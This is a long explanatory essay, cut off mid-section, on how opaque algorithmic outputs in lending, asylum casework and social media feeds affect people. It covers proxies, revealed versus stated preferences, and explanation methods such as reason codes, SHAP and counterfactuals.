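# Opaque algorithmic decisions: how they affect people, why they depart from people's values, and what explanation and accountability rights require

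## How an opaque output reaches a person

Banks, employers, welfare agencies and health insurers use software to assess people, and social media companies use it to choose what people see. The software takes in data and returns a score, a ranking, a recommendation or a decision. The *affected person* is the person the result is about or is produced for. The result is an *opaque output* if that person cannot find out or cannot understand what it is based on. The organisation that uses the output is the *deployer*, and the one that built the system is the *developer*. The two are often different organisations, so the deployer's staff may know little more about the system than the affected person does.

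An opaque output may be perfectly accurate. The affected person just has no good way to tell.

### One application from start to finish

One example is a woman in the United States who applies online for a personal loan. Lenders there have to give reasons when they refuse someone, so more of the process is visible than in many other fields.

The lender first collects data about the applicant. Some of it comes from the form she fills in, so she knows what she told the lender. The lender also obtains her credit report, a record of her past borrowing kept by a credit reporting company. She can ask for a copy, but the application form does not include one.

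A model, here a mathematical formula, then turns the data into a score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, explains in *What is a credit score?* that a credit score is a prediction of behaviour, such as how likely a person is to repay a loan on time. Companies also use such scores for tenant screening and insurance. The prediction is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a system predicts or maximises in place of what matters. The lender cares about profitable lending, and on-time repayment is the part of it that past records capture. The applicant can buy a score of her own, but it will probably not be the one the lender looked at. According to an older CFPB report, *The impact of differences between consumer and creditor purchased credit scores*, so many scores are on the market that the lender may well use a different model from the one behind hers.

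Next, the lender applies a minimum passing score, which it sets as a business decision. If it raises that minimum by ten points, some people who would have got a loan last week will not get one this week, although nothing about them has changed. Some lenders also send applications with middling scores, known as the "gray band", to a member of staff. Others refuse automatically on a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, regardless of the rest of the record. The applicant cannot tell which of these routes her application took.

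If the lender refuses, it has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify her. The notice must contain the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Each reason is usually a *reason code*, a short statement of a factor that counted most against an applicant. The CFPB's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, accepts several ways of picking these factors. One is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and to report the factors on which she fell furthest short. With invented numbers and a pass mark of 200, the calculation looks like this:

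| Factor | Average points of applicants who just passed | Her points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 120 | 115 | 5 |
| Length of residence | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| Age of automobile | 37 | 22 | 15 |
| Total | 202 | 157 | 45 |

The lender would list "length of residence" first and "age of automobile" second, and could stop there. Under the commentary, a creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and may write "length of residence" instead of the more informative "too short a period of residence." It must list the age of her car if that was a main reason, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. She cannot learn from these reasons alone that she missed by 43 points, or whether another two years at the same address would have been enough.

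When the refusal is based on a credit report, the lender must also send her the credit score it used, the key factors that affected that score, and the contact details of the company that supplied the report, according to the CFPB's *What can I do if my credit application was denied*. She therefore receives two lists of short phrases, one explaining the score and one explaining the refusal. The lists need not match, and the lender may not send the list explaining the score in place of the one explaining the refusal.

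Her options depend on what she thinks went wrong. If the report contains a mistake, she can dispute it with the credit reporting company, which has to investigate and correct any error it finds. If she still disagrees, she can generally add a statement to her file. She can also complain if she suspects unlawful discrimination. The dispute procedure does not help an applicant who accepts every fact on file but thinks the lender gave too much weight to her address. She might once have made that case to a loan officer in person. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that an automated process may give her no similar chance to object, even to plain errors in the file.

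### Why the grounds stay hidden

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that people tend to confuse. The first is deliberate secrecy. A company may hide its model from competitors, or from applicants who would tailor their answers to it, and a government may have similar motives. Secrecy also affects people who go to court. Katyal observes in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article from about 2019, that proprietary algorithms are resistant to discovery, the procedure for obtaining the other side's documents in a lawsuit.

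Burrell's second source of opacity is a lack of technical knowledge. Reading computer code or a table of statistical coefficients is a specialist skill. If the lender published its whole model, most applicants would understand their refusal no better, though a journalist or an advice charity might be able to help them.

The third source of opacity is the scale and complexity of learned models, which even specialists struggle to understand. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts many numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a collection of past examples, so nobody writes the rule down. Burrell examined a small neural network (a model built from layers of simple connected units) that recognised handwritten digits. A person might tell a 7 from an 8 by looking for a bar or a closed loop, but the network's internal units did not divide the task up in any such way. Burrell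 could inspect every weight, but doing so did not yield a reason that a person would recognise.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are far larger, and they are now used in decisions of this kind. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) describes recruiters using them, sometimes ad hoc and sometimes at scale, to evaluate candidates, match people to jobs, rank applicants and assess skills. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) studied ten such models and found that the training they receive after their initial training on text made their hiring decisions more alike, and that the share of applicants rejected across the models rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

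A fourth source of opacity, in addition to Burrell's three, is that the affected person may not know that anyone used a system at all. People who know a system was used can at least ask about it, even if its workings are secret. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. While 93% had heard of driverless cars, only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone is likely to repay a loan, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. The survey measured general awareness, not whether people knew what had happened in their own case. The share who know that may be lower still, because someone can have heard of such tools without knowing that one processed their claim.

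The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, has piloted a language model that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, for the officials who decide the claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that technical specialists checked every summary first and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or had information missing. A sample of the resulting decisions showed no change in quality, but the pilots were small and the officials never saw the summaries that had been removed. In a written answer to Parliament on 27 April 2026, the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris said that the department does not release "process and/or tooling details" to claimants, and that the introduction of AI had not changed this.

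The campaign group Open Rights Group adds in its June 2026 briefing, *AI in Asylum Decisions*, that claimants cannot see or correct the summaries and that caseworkers have no duty to check them against the transcript. If that is right, a claimant whose summary left out an episode of persecution would have no reason to suspect it, and might read a refusal as the official's judgement on the full interview. It is unclear how many claims the tool has affected. According to the briefing, the tool was fully introduced in April 2026, but on 28 April Norris described it as "not yet fully operational" in the Home Office's second *Asylum* reply (2026).

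Even a simple rule can be opaque to the person it affects. The invented scorecard above only adds a few numbers and compares the total with 200, but to the woman with the letter it is about as opaque as a neural network would be, because she has neither the points nor the pass mark. Similarly, an employer's filter that rejects everyone without a certain qualification may be a single line of code, but the applicant sees only the rejection.

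Simple software can also mislead people who have read the rules carefully. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish rules that people write and programmers then code, models that learn to imitate past human judgements, and models that learn to predict an outcome. Hand-written rules involve no machine learning, but much still goes wrong with them. Programmers make mistakes when they translate a policy into code, and where the policy is vague they fill the gap with their own interpretation. A claimant who has studied the published policy will then expect one result and get another, and nothing in the policy will explain the difference. Over about twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on evidence from flawed accounting software that used no machine learning.

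A simple rule has the advantage that its deployer could explain it fully in a paragraph, by choice or under a court order. The deployer of a large learned model may be unable to explain it fully, and what it can offer instead is a separate technical question.

### Deciding about a person, selecting for a person

Some outputs are decisions *about* a person, such as a refused loan, a cut in benefits, a rejected job application or an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. The person can usually say what they lost or were refused, and when, even if the reasons are obscure.

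Other outputs select items for a person, such as the posts in a social media feed, recommended videos or suggested products. The steps resemble those of the loan, but some important ones are missing. The data are mostly records of what the user has clicked on, watched or skipped. The system scores each item it might show, and in *engagement-based ranking* that score reflects the predicted chance that the user will click, reply, share or linger. Screen space is limited, so the system puts the highest-scoring items at the top rather than applying a fixed pass mark. The process ends there, and nobody notifies the user of what the ranking left out. If the platform offers a "not interested" button, the user can object to an item that appeared but cannot ask about one that did not.

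A feed's stakes are also distributed differently, because any effect it has on a person's mood, knowledge or use of time builds up over thousands of small selections. One badly chosen video wastes a few seconds, which isn't worth an appeal, and hardly anyone would want a letter explaining it.

Some outputs fall under both descriptions. In September 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, filed a charge with the US employment discrimination agency over Facebook's advertising tools, contending that they let employers show adverts for roofing, driving and other jobs to men only. Katyal recounts that the lawyers had trouble even identifying plaintiffs. "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing," one of them explained. A woman looking for driving work would have seen an ordinary selection of adverts, but the effect on her was close to having an application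 rejected without ever having had the chance to apply.

### Values, preferences and choices

A system that selects things for people must estimate what they want, which can mean several different things. Suppose a nurse watches television series in the evening.

A *value* is something a person considers important in how they live and uses to judge their own wishes and habits. The nurse values being alert and patient with people on the ward.

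A *stated preference* is what a person says they want when asked. If a friend asks, the nurse says they would like to be asleep by eleven on work nights.

A *choice* is the act of taking one of the options available at a particular moment. For example, an episode ends on a cliffhanger at five to eleven on Tuesday, and the nurse presses "next".

A *revealed preference* is a preference that an observer infers from a person's behaviour. A streaming service that has recorded a customer watching late on many Tuesdays infers that the customer likes to watch late at night.

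The revealed preference is an interpretation of the nurse's choice. To infer it, the observer has to assume that the nurse knew the alternatives and pressed the button out of a considered wish, but tiredness or the design of the screen might explain the choice just as well. The nurse's behaviour also depended on the options offered. If the service had asked at nine o'clock when to stop for the night, the nurse might have answered "eleven" and kept to it, and the record would then support the opposite inference.

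Stated preferences can also mislead. People give the answer that sounds respectable, or answer a question they had never thought about before being asked. The nurse may sincerely believe in the eleven o'clock bedtime and still, on reflection, consider the late episodes the best part of a hard week.

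## Why an output can depart from what a person values

An output can depart from what a person values for several reasons, and a remedy for one often does nothing about the others. A streaming service that infers a love of late nights from a nurse's viewing record may have misread the evidence. A lender can read the evidence correctly, predict an applicant's repayments as well as anyone could, and still harm her greatly by refusing the loan.

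### A proxy takes the place of the goal

Software can only rank by something it can calculate, and it cannot directly calculate what a person values. Developers use a proxy instead, often with good reason. For example, posts that people reply to are probably more interesting on average than posts they ignore. But sorting by a proxy and keeping only the top of the list tends to favour items that score high for the wrong reason. People reply to posts that infuriate them as well as posts that interest them, so the posts most likely to get a reply will include many infuriating ones.

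Suppose a platform gives a reply 10 points and a like 1 point (the weights are invented). Post A is a jibe about the user's home town, which the user has a 5% chance of replying to and a 2% chance of liking. Post B is a set of photos from a friend's walk, which the user has a 0.5% chance of replying to and a 20% chance of liking.

- Post A: 10 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.52
- Post B: 10 × 0.005 + 1 × 0.20 = 0.25

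Post A goes first even if the user would rather see B. All four predictions may be accurate, but the order also depends on the weight given to a reply. If a reply counted for less than 4 points, B would go first. The user cannot see or change the weight.

Real formulas have more terms. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified one that gives 1 point to a like, 3 to a comment and 10 to a share, adds credit for expected viewing time, and subtracts points for probable clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news. The subtractions imply that engagement alone is a poor guide. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a full ranking formula often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments. The paper, which came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports no consensus on how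 to find the weights that would keep users coming back in the long run. A platform can test only a few combinations, so a weight such as the 10 for a share may be partly a guess.

Companies also use proxies in layers. In the scheme that Cunningham and colleagues set out, the company may aim at daily active users, while a team works towards a change in some metric over six to twelve months. The engineers who decide whether to launch a feature look at clicks over a week or two, and the ranking formula contains only the predicted chance of a click. Each measure stands in for the one above it and can diverge from it. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality terms. After a month these users were more active by most metrics, but after two years they were less active, so engineers relying on a two-week test would probably have chosen the wrong feed.

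### Behaviour read as desire

Engagement-based ranking also relies on revealed preferences. It treats a user's engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

Brown shows that the same logged behavior can have many explanations. Suppose a log records that someone scrolled past one video and stopped at the next for twelve seconds. They may like videos of that kind and want more. The video may have caught their eye even though they have no preference between the two, or consider it a waste of time and would have preferred the one they skipped, or would have preferred something else entirely. They may have watched it because they hated it, or they may have looked up from the phone because their spouse started talking.

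The nurse's late episodes raised the same doubt, which goes back to economist Amartya Sen's work in the 1970s. Brown ties it to philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have, and concludes that feeds built on such signals frustrate second-order desires by design. That seems too strong a claim about every signal. Bookmarking a post or following someone takes more thought than lingering, and participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues found that such deliberate actions tended to better predict whether people would return. But an action that takes effort can still be a poor guide to what someone values, as the angry reply to post A was.

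A person can also misread the system's output. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who notices that her feed is full of content for conservative Muslim women. The system chose the content because of the neighbourhood she lives in, but Farah cannot see this. She takes the content as evidence about her character, concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and distances herself from her family.

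### The deployer's costs set the threshold

In a loan decision nobody has to guess what the applicant wants, because she has applied for it. The gap opens elsewhere. Suppose a lender gains 100 when a borrower repays and loses 900 when a borrower defaults. If *d* is the chance of default, the lender's expected profit on a loan is

100 × (1 − *d*) − 900 × *d* = 100 − 1,000*d*

which is positive only when *d* is below 10%. An applicant with a 12% risk brings an expected loss of 20, so the lender refuses her. Yet 88 out of 100 people like her would repay. If the lender approved all 100, it would gain 8,800 from those 88 and lose 10,800 on the other 12.

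The lender may refuse her even if its prediction is correct and it agrees that she would most likely repay. It refuses her because of its cut-off, which equals its own gain divided by the sum of its own gain and loss. If the lender could recover more from defaulters and lost only 400 on each, the cut-off would rise to 20% and she would get the loan with the same record.

The rule does not take into account what the applicant loses if she is refused. Suppose she would use the loan to buy a car she needs for work, and the loan is worth 300 on average to someone in her position, after subtracting the harm a default would do to the borrower. Refusing her saves the lender 20 and costs her 300. The rule would refuse her whether she lost 30 or 30,000.

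A lender can fairly reply that a business that ignores its losses will soon be unable to lend. It could also offer her a more expensive loan. If the gain on a repaid loan rose to 150, the cut-off would be about 14%, and she would pass, provided the higher price did not cause more borrowers to default. Even so, the lender's accounts show the bad loans it made but not the refused applicants who would have repaid, so it learns about only one of its two kinds of mistake.

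### What the data leave out

The 12% figure describes a group of people whose records look like hers. Perhaps she missed two payments because she was in hospital. Her file shows the missed payments but not the hospital stay, so the model groups her with people who missed payments for any reason.

Brown discusses the complaint, familiar from debates about criminal law, that judging people in this way amounts to guilt by membership in a "reference class", the group a statistic is about. Brown sees little problem with people using such statistics to make decisions about their own lives. Someone deciding whether to have a child can sensibly ask how parenthood has turned out for similar people. But that person can consider the statistic alongside everything else she knows, while the loan applicant, who knows about the hospital, has no way to add it to the calculation.

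More data would help in her case, but some circumstances lie in the future, such as a job that starts next month, and others are too rare for a model to learn from. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) proves a version of the rarity problem for matters of taste. Many recommendation systems treat people's tastes as a table, with a row for each user and a column for each item. They observe some of the entries and fill in the rest with the simplest pattern that fits. Suppose a minority of users like only niche items, the majority like only popular ones, and the system has never shown a minority user a niche item they like. The simplest and sparsest completed table then gives every niche item a zero for every user, so the system has no basis for recommending one. In small examples, this can happen when as few as 2 entries out of 100 are unobserved.

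### Users who want two things at once

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) present the most developed theory of why feeds disappoint people. They model a platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

The user in the model has a reflective side and an impulsive side. Items arrive one at a time. While the reflective side is interested, each item is worth *v* to it on average. To see each item, the user gives up another activity worth *W*. After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability *q*. Each item has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive side. If it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness", as with a bowl of crisps.

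On average, then, the reflective side wants 1/(1 − *q*) items. Once it has had enough, the user stays for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on impulse, gets nothing from them and loses *W* each time. This gives

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective side can foresee all this, and the user stays away altogether if the net benefit would be negative. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, some invented feeds compare as follows:

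| Feed | Items wanted | Items on impulse | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer (*q* = 0.875, *p* = 0) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.75) | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.833) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Beyond the limit (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.9) | – | – | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

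When sessions grow from 5 items to 8, the platform cannot tell from their length whether the user's benefit has risen to 8 or fallen to 2. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions keep getting longer until the user gains nothing from a visit and abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when moreishness is all a platform can vary, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

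They also proved, more generally, that whenever the content that maximises engagement is strictly worse for the user than the best content available, it is more moreish than the best content, or it keeps the user interested for longer while giving less value per item, or both. The second can happen even to someone with perfect self-control. For example, a repair might be explained over ten videos when five would do. If each video takes up time worth 1 to the user, ten videos worth 1.3 each give a net gain of 3, whereas five worth 2 each would give 5.

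In this model, maximising engagement gives the user nearly the best possible result if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For example, if moreishness is at most 0.1, values are within 0.05 of 2, and the best sessions last 5 items, the user loses at most about 0.7 from a benefit of about 5. Some moreishness can even be good for the user, since content that appeals to impulse is often more enjoyable on reflection too.

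The results depend on strong assumptions that users can estimate in advance what a visit will bring them and that past use does not create habits, although Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habit may play a major part in overuse. The most important assumption is that the reflective side's preferences are the person's actual ones. This is a moral or philosophical choice that the mathematics neither supports nor undermines.

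### Steering the system, alone or together

Users also try to influence what they are shown, for example by skipping videos they half want to watch so that similar ones appear less often. Shirali (2025) asked how far ahead a user must think for this to be worth the effort, in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*.

In this model the reflective side decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive side determines for how long. The system maximises engagement, and after each decision it updates its estimate of what type of user it is serving. Take someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Refusing the songs tells the system something, but she gives up a little pleasure each time. Other users really do prefer the singer. When those users dominate the system's expectations, refusal pays only if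 she plans over a horizon longer than

*r*(calm) / (*r*(calm) − *r*(singer))

where *r* is the reward she gets from each. If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, she has to look more than 5 steps ahead. If the singer is worth 9, the figure is 10. The hardest temptations to train out of a feed are therefore the ones that are nearly as good as what she wants. A user with a shorter horizon accepts everything, and the system goes on serving what holds her longest.

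This becomes easier if she can send a signal that leaves her slightly worse off. Suppose she can press a button that only registers disinterest, that pressing it lowers her payoff by 1, and that the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does. The required horizon then falls from 5 to 3.5. The signal is believable because sending it leaves her worse off, and she no longer has to refuse every distracting song to show what she prefers.

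Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the system can accurately predict how each type of user behaves. But someone using an opaque feed may not know whether skipping a song counts more than pausing it, or whether the button does anything, so the formula probably understates the real burden.

Some users act together. In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people see. Their model of collective protest again uses the table of users and items, but this time the system keeps only the strongest patterns, which preserves the majority's tastes and loses the minority's. If everyone follows their own taste, majority users get their favourite items, while minority users get popular items that are worth nothing to them.

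Fedorova and colleagues proved that if a group of majority users deliberately engages with one niche item, the system will, under certain conditions, show it to the people who like only that item. The extra engagement must be strong enough for the system to retain the item's pattern, but weaker than any majority user's interest in their own favourite. Majority users then still get their favourites, but the rest of the minority are not guaranteed to get theirs.

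The protest also raises the platform's engagement. If 1,000 people each add 3 units, the total rises by 3,000. This follows almost directly from the set-up, which defines platform engagement as the sum of everyone's interactions and assumes that protesters add theirs on top of their usual ones. If they spent less time on other posts instead, the gain would shrink or disappear. Still, the result suggests that a company tracking only engagement could mistake a protest for a success.

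### The case for revealed preference

A defender of revealed preference could object that Kleinberg and colleagues, like Shirali, assume their conclusion, because they label one side of the user as the real one and then find that behaviour misrepresents it. The defender could also question why the reflective side should be trusted. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, gives the usual examples. People say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger. They want a town centre full of independent bookshops and buy their books online. People tend to give flattering answers in surveys because they don't have to act on them, whereas someone who orders the burger has to pay for it and eat it. Economists call the gap between what people say they would do and what they do *hypothetical bias*. According to *Combining stated and revealed preferences*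 (2025), most economists long thought this bias disqualified surveys altogether.

There are also practical arguments for revealed preference. Edelman (2021), a critic of it, concedes in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* that it is hard to displace because it is simple, robust, detailed and applicable to anything. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users kept on a roughly chronological feed for months or years spent substantially less time on the platform, and were less likely to return, than users whose feeds were ranked by engagement. Returning to an app is a more deliberate act than lingering over a post, so this is the best evidence for defenders of revealed preference.

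In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a person's reflective side decides whether to visit, so a feed that draws more visits is probably giving people more than the alternative. But a visit shows only that the feed is better than staying away. The user in the third row of the table keeps coming back for a benefit of 2 when 5 was available. The experiments also compared chronological feeds with complete ranking formulas, including quality terms, so their results cannot be attributed to engagement alone. Some visits also involve little decision, as when a user opens a video directly from a friend's message.

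The argument from cost needs a similar qualification. Each item watched on impulse takes *W* from the user, just as the burger costs money, but the user isn't weighing that loss at the time. Behaviour is good evidence of what people want when they had the alternatives in mind and considered what they would give up. Even then, it may be evidence of something narrower. *Private and Public Preferences* gives the case of a man who joins a riot against the government. He would evidently rather riot than not, but he may not want a change of government, and may only think it dangerous to stay out. Someone who stays on a platform because all their friends are there is in a similar but milder position.

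Philosophical defenders of revealed preference can accept all of this. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, keeps a behavioural account of preference but accepts that describing a person's options requires some appeal to their mental states. The nurse's options at five to eleven might be "one more episode or none", or "one more episode or a clear head on the ward", and a log of button presses is not enough to tell which.

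People can also act in conflicting ways. Brown describes an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set screen-time limits on their phones that they could not easily override. Some 78% set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks, without being paid to, and screen time fell by 16%. Setting a limit is also behaviour, and it means giving something up. If hours of scrolling reveal a preference, so does the limit, and something other than behaviour has to decide between them.

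None of this makes surveys reliable. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) acknowledges that people's true preferences may be impossible to determine, and claims only that answers given with time to reflect come closer to them than behaviour does. The study asked people about the feeds of invented characters to discourage answers that made the participants look good, but those answers may be further from how people think about their own feeds. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), on how people judge AI responses, found that stated preferences are useful, but what they predict depends on what is measured. General priorities matched the broad pattern of people's judgements, but information about an individual only slightly improved predictions of that person's rankings.

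A platform that switched to stated preferences would also need a new proxy. It can survey only a small fraction of users about a small fraction of posts, so it has to predict the remaining answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that such predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the answers people gave, where 1 is a perfect match. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, more modestly, using surveys to check the engagement data. If users report being less satisfied after changes that lengthen their sessions, the platform has reason to rely less on session length, even if it doesn't know what any one user wants.

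## What an explanation of a model can and cannot show

Someone who suspects an output is wrong usually starts by asking how the system reached it. Developers can answer in several ways, which are easiest to compare on a model small enough to check by hand.

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula:

score = income in thousands ÷ 2 − 10 × missed payments + 2 × years at the address

The pass mark is 15. An applicant with an income of 30,000, one missed payment and three years at her address gets 15 − 10 + 6 = 11, so the lender refuses her.

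### Reason codes and feature attribution

A reason code names one of the factors that counted most against her, and identifying those factors requires comparing her with someone else. The table compares her points with invented averages for two groups.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −6 | −5 |
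| Years at the address | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 11 | 15 | 25 |

Compared with the people who narrowly passed, she is 4 points short on missed payments and 2 short on income, but 2 points ahead on years at the address. Compared with all applicants, she is 5 short on income, 5 short on missed payments and 4 short on years at the address. Her three years at the address count in her favour in the first comparison and against her in the second. Both comparisons are correct, and she cannot tell from a list of factors which one the lender made.

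A *feature attribution* goes further and gives a number for each input, saying how much it moved the output. One influential method is SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula for the attribution φ of feature *j*:

φ(*j*) = sum over all *S* of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

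Here *n* is the number of features, *S* is any set of features that leaves out *j*, and |*S*| is the size of that set. *v*(*S*) is the applicant's expected score given only the features in *S*. The second bracket is the change in that expected score when feature *j* is also known. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*.

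Someone who knows nothing about the applicant would expect the average score of 25. Learning her income would lower that to 20, learning of the missed payment to 15, and learning her years at the address to 11. The attributions are −5, −5 and −4, which add up to the whole gap between 25 and 11. If the three features are unrelated to one another, the order in which they are learned makes no difference, because this formula adds them. The order would matter in a model where missed payments counted only for people who had recently moved, and SHAP would split the joint effect by averaging over the possible orders. That is a reasonable convention, but others would give different attributions.

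The applicant still does not know what would have got her the loan. An attribution of −5 for income does not show how much more income she needed, and it is relative to the average applicant.

### The nearest application that would have passed

A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the output to change. For this applicant, any one of these would have been enough:

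- an income 8,000 higher, which adds 4 points
- two more years at the address, which also adds 4
- no missed payment, which adds 10

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to find such statements for models that nobody can work through by hand. Where training adjusts a model's weights, their method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead, looking for the *x*′ that solves

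min over *x*′, max over λ: λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the applicant's actual record, and *x*′ is the altered record
- *f* is the trained model, with its weights held fixed
- *y*′ is the output wanted, here a score of 15
- *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the two records
- λ is a number that sets how heavily to penalise missing the target

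In practice, a program solves for *x*′, then repeatedly raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to *y*′. Suppose that only the years at the address may vary and that each extra year adds 0.25 to the distance. With λ at 1/16, the best answer is one and a half more years, which leaves her at 14, one point short. With λ at 10, the best answer is almost exactly two more years, which leaves her less than a hundredth of a point short.

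The distance needs a common scale, since 8,000 of income and two years are not comparable as they stand. Wachter and colleagues suggest, as a first choice,

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = sum over features *k* of |*x*(*k*) − *x*′(*k*)| ÷ MAD(*k*)

where MAD(*k*), the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature *k* typically varies. To find it, one takes the median of that feature, measures how far each person is from it, and takes the median of those distances. A change then counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that alter only a few features, which are easier to explain.

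If the MADs are 10,000 for income, one for missed payments and four years for time at the address, the three changes have distances of 0.8, 1 and 0.5, so two more years at the address is the nearest. But a search that treated missed payments as a continuous quantity could remove four-tenths of a missed payment, at a distance of only 0.4. The altered record has to describe a possible person as well as a similar one. Wachter and colleagues point out that this requirement is hardest to meet with images, where changes too small to see can alter a model's output.

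The applicant may be unable to change her record to match *x*′, even if *x*′ describes a possible person. For example, she cannot undo a missed payment. Later research on *recourse*, a person's ability to obtain a better output by changing something within their power, therefore limits the search to changes the person can make. In the notation above, *x*′ must belong to a set *A*(*x*) of records reachable from *x*, and the distance is replaced by a measure of the effort needed to reach *x*′. For this applicant, *A*(*x*) would exclude any record without the missed payment and any with fewer years at her address than she already has, unless she moved house.

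She cannot always change one feature without changing another. If she moved to another town for a better-paid job, her years at the address would drop to zero. With an income of 38,000, she would then score 19 − 10 = 9, less than she has now, and she would need an income of 50,000 to pass. Waiting two years is safer, but only if the lender keeps the same formula and pass mark.

Restricting explanations to what she can change can also hide mistakes in her record. If the missed payment is a clerical error, it is the most useful thing for her to know about, because she could challenge it this week. A lender that reported only achievable changes would leave it out, and she might wait two years for a loan she should already have.

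### Choosing which explanation to report

The lender has several true counterfactuals and will probably report one or two. If it would rather not draw attention to the address, which counts against tenants who move often, it can truthfully tell the applicant that she needed 8,000 more in income.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as cherry-picked if it is not the one that ranks highest by the criterion the provider actually adopted. The ranking includes every explanation that the provider's models and methods can produce for that person, and a fixed rule breaks ties. With the distances above, the lender should report the address, so reporting income is cherry-picking.

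The lender could also pick the criterion after seeing the results. If it divided each change by the highest value on its files, say 200,000 for income and 20 years for address, the income change would have a distance of 0.04 and the address change 0.1, so income would rank first. A rule that favours changing the fewest features would rank them equally, because each changes one. Hinns and colleagues call such selective disclosure of the procedure "omittance".

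Researchers used Adult, a standard set of census records, to test whether an auditor would notice a provider secretly breaking its own rule for choosing explanations. The provider claimed to report whichever explanation altered the fewest features, but avoided any that altered sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who had the code, the model and the claimed rule would have found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases, but 8 of the first 100 exposed the practice.

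Auditors usually have less access than that, which makes chance a problem. The generator in these tests swaps in random values from other people's records until the prediction changes, so each run can give a different answer. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run could alter any feature and the other could alter only non-sensitive ones. The restricted run altered fewer features on average in 25 pairs, so an auditor looking for suspiciously poor explanations could easily have suspected the wrong provider.

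These figures come from one dataset and mostly one generator, and a more thorough search would produce less varied results. But with any dataset or generator, an auditor can rerun the declared procedure to confirm that it produces the reported explanation, and this won't reveal what else the provider ran and discarded. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the procedure in advance, including the random seeds, and having regulators and industries agree on standards for each field.

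Counterfactuals can also mislead when they are chosen honestly. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some counterfactuals for black students changed their race, while those for white students did not. A counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because a smaller change to another input may have produced the same result.

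### Explanations that do not match the model

A counterfactual is at least a true statement about the model if someone has run the altered record through it, but an explanation fitted after the fact may not be. LIME, a common method of this second kind, creates many slightly altered copies of a person's record, collects the model's output for each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. The weights in that formula serve as the explanation.

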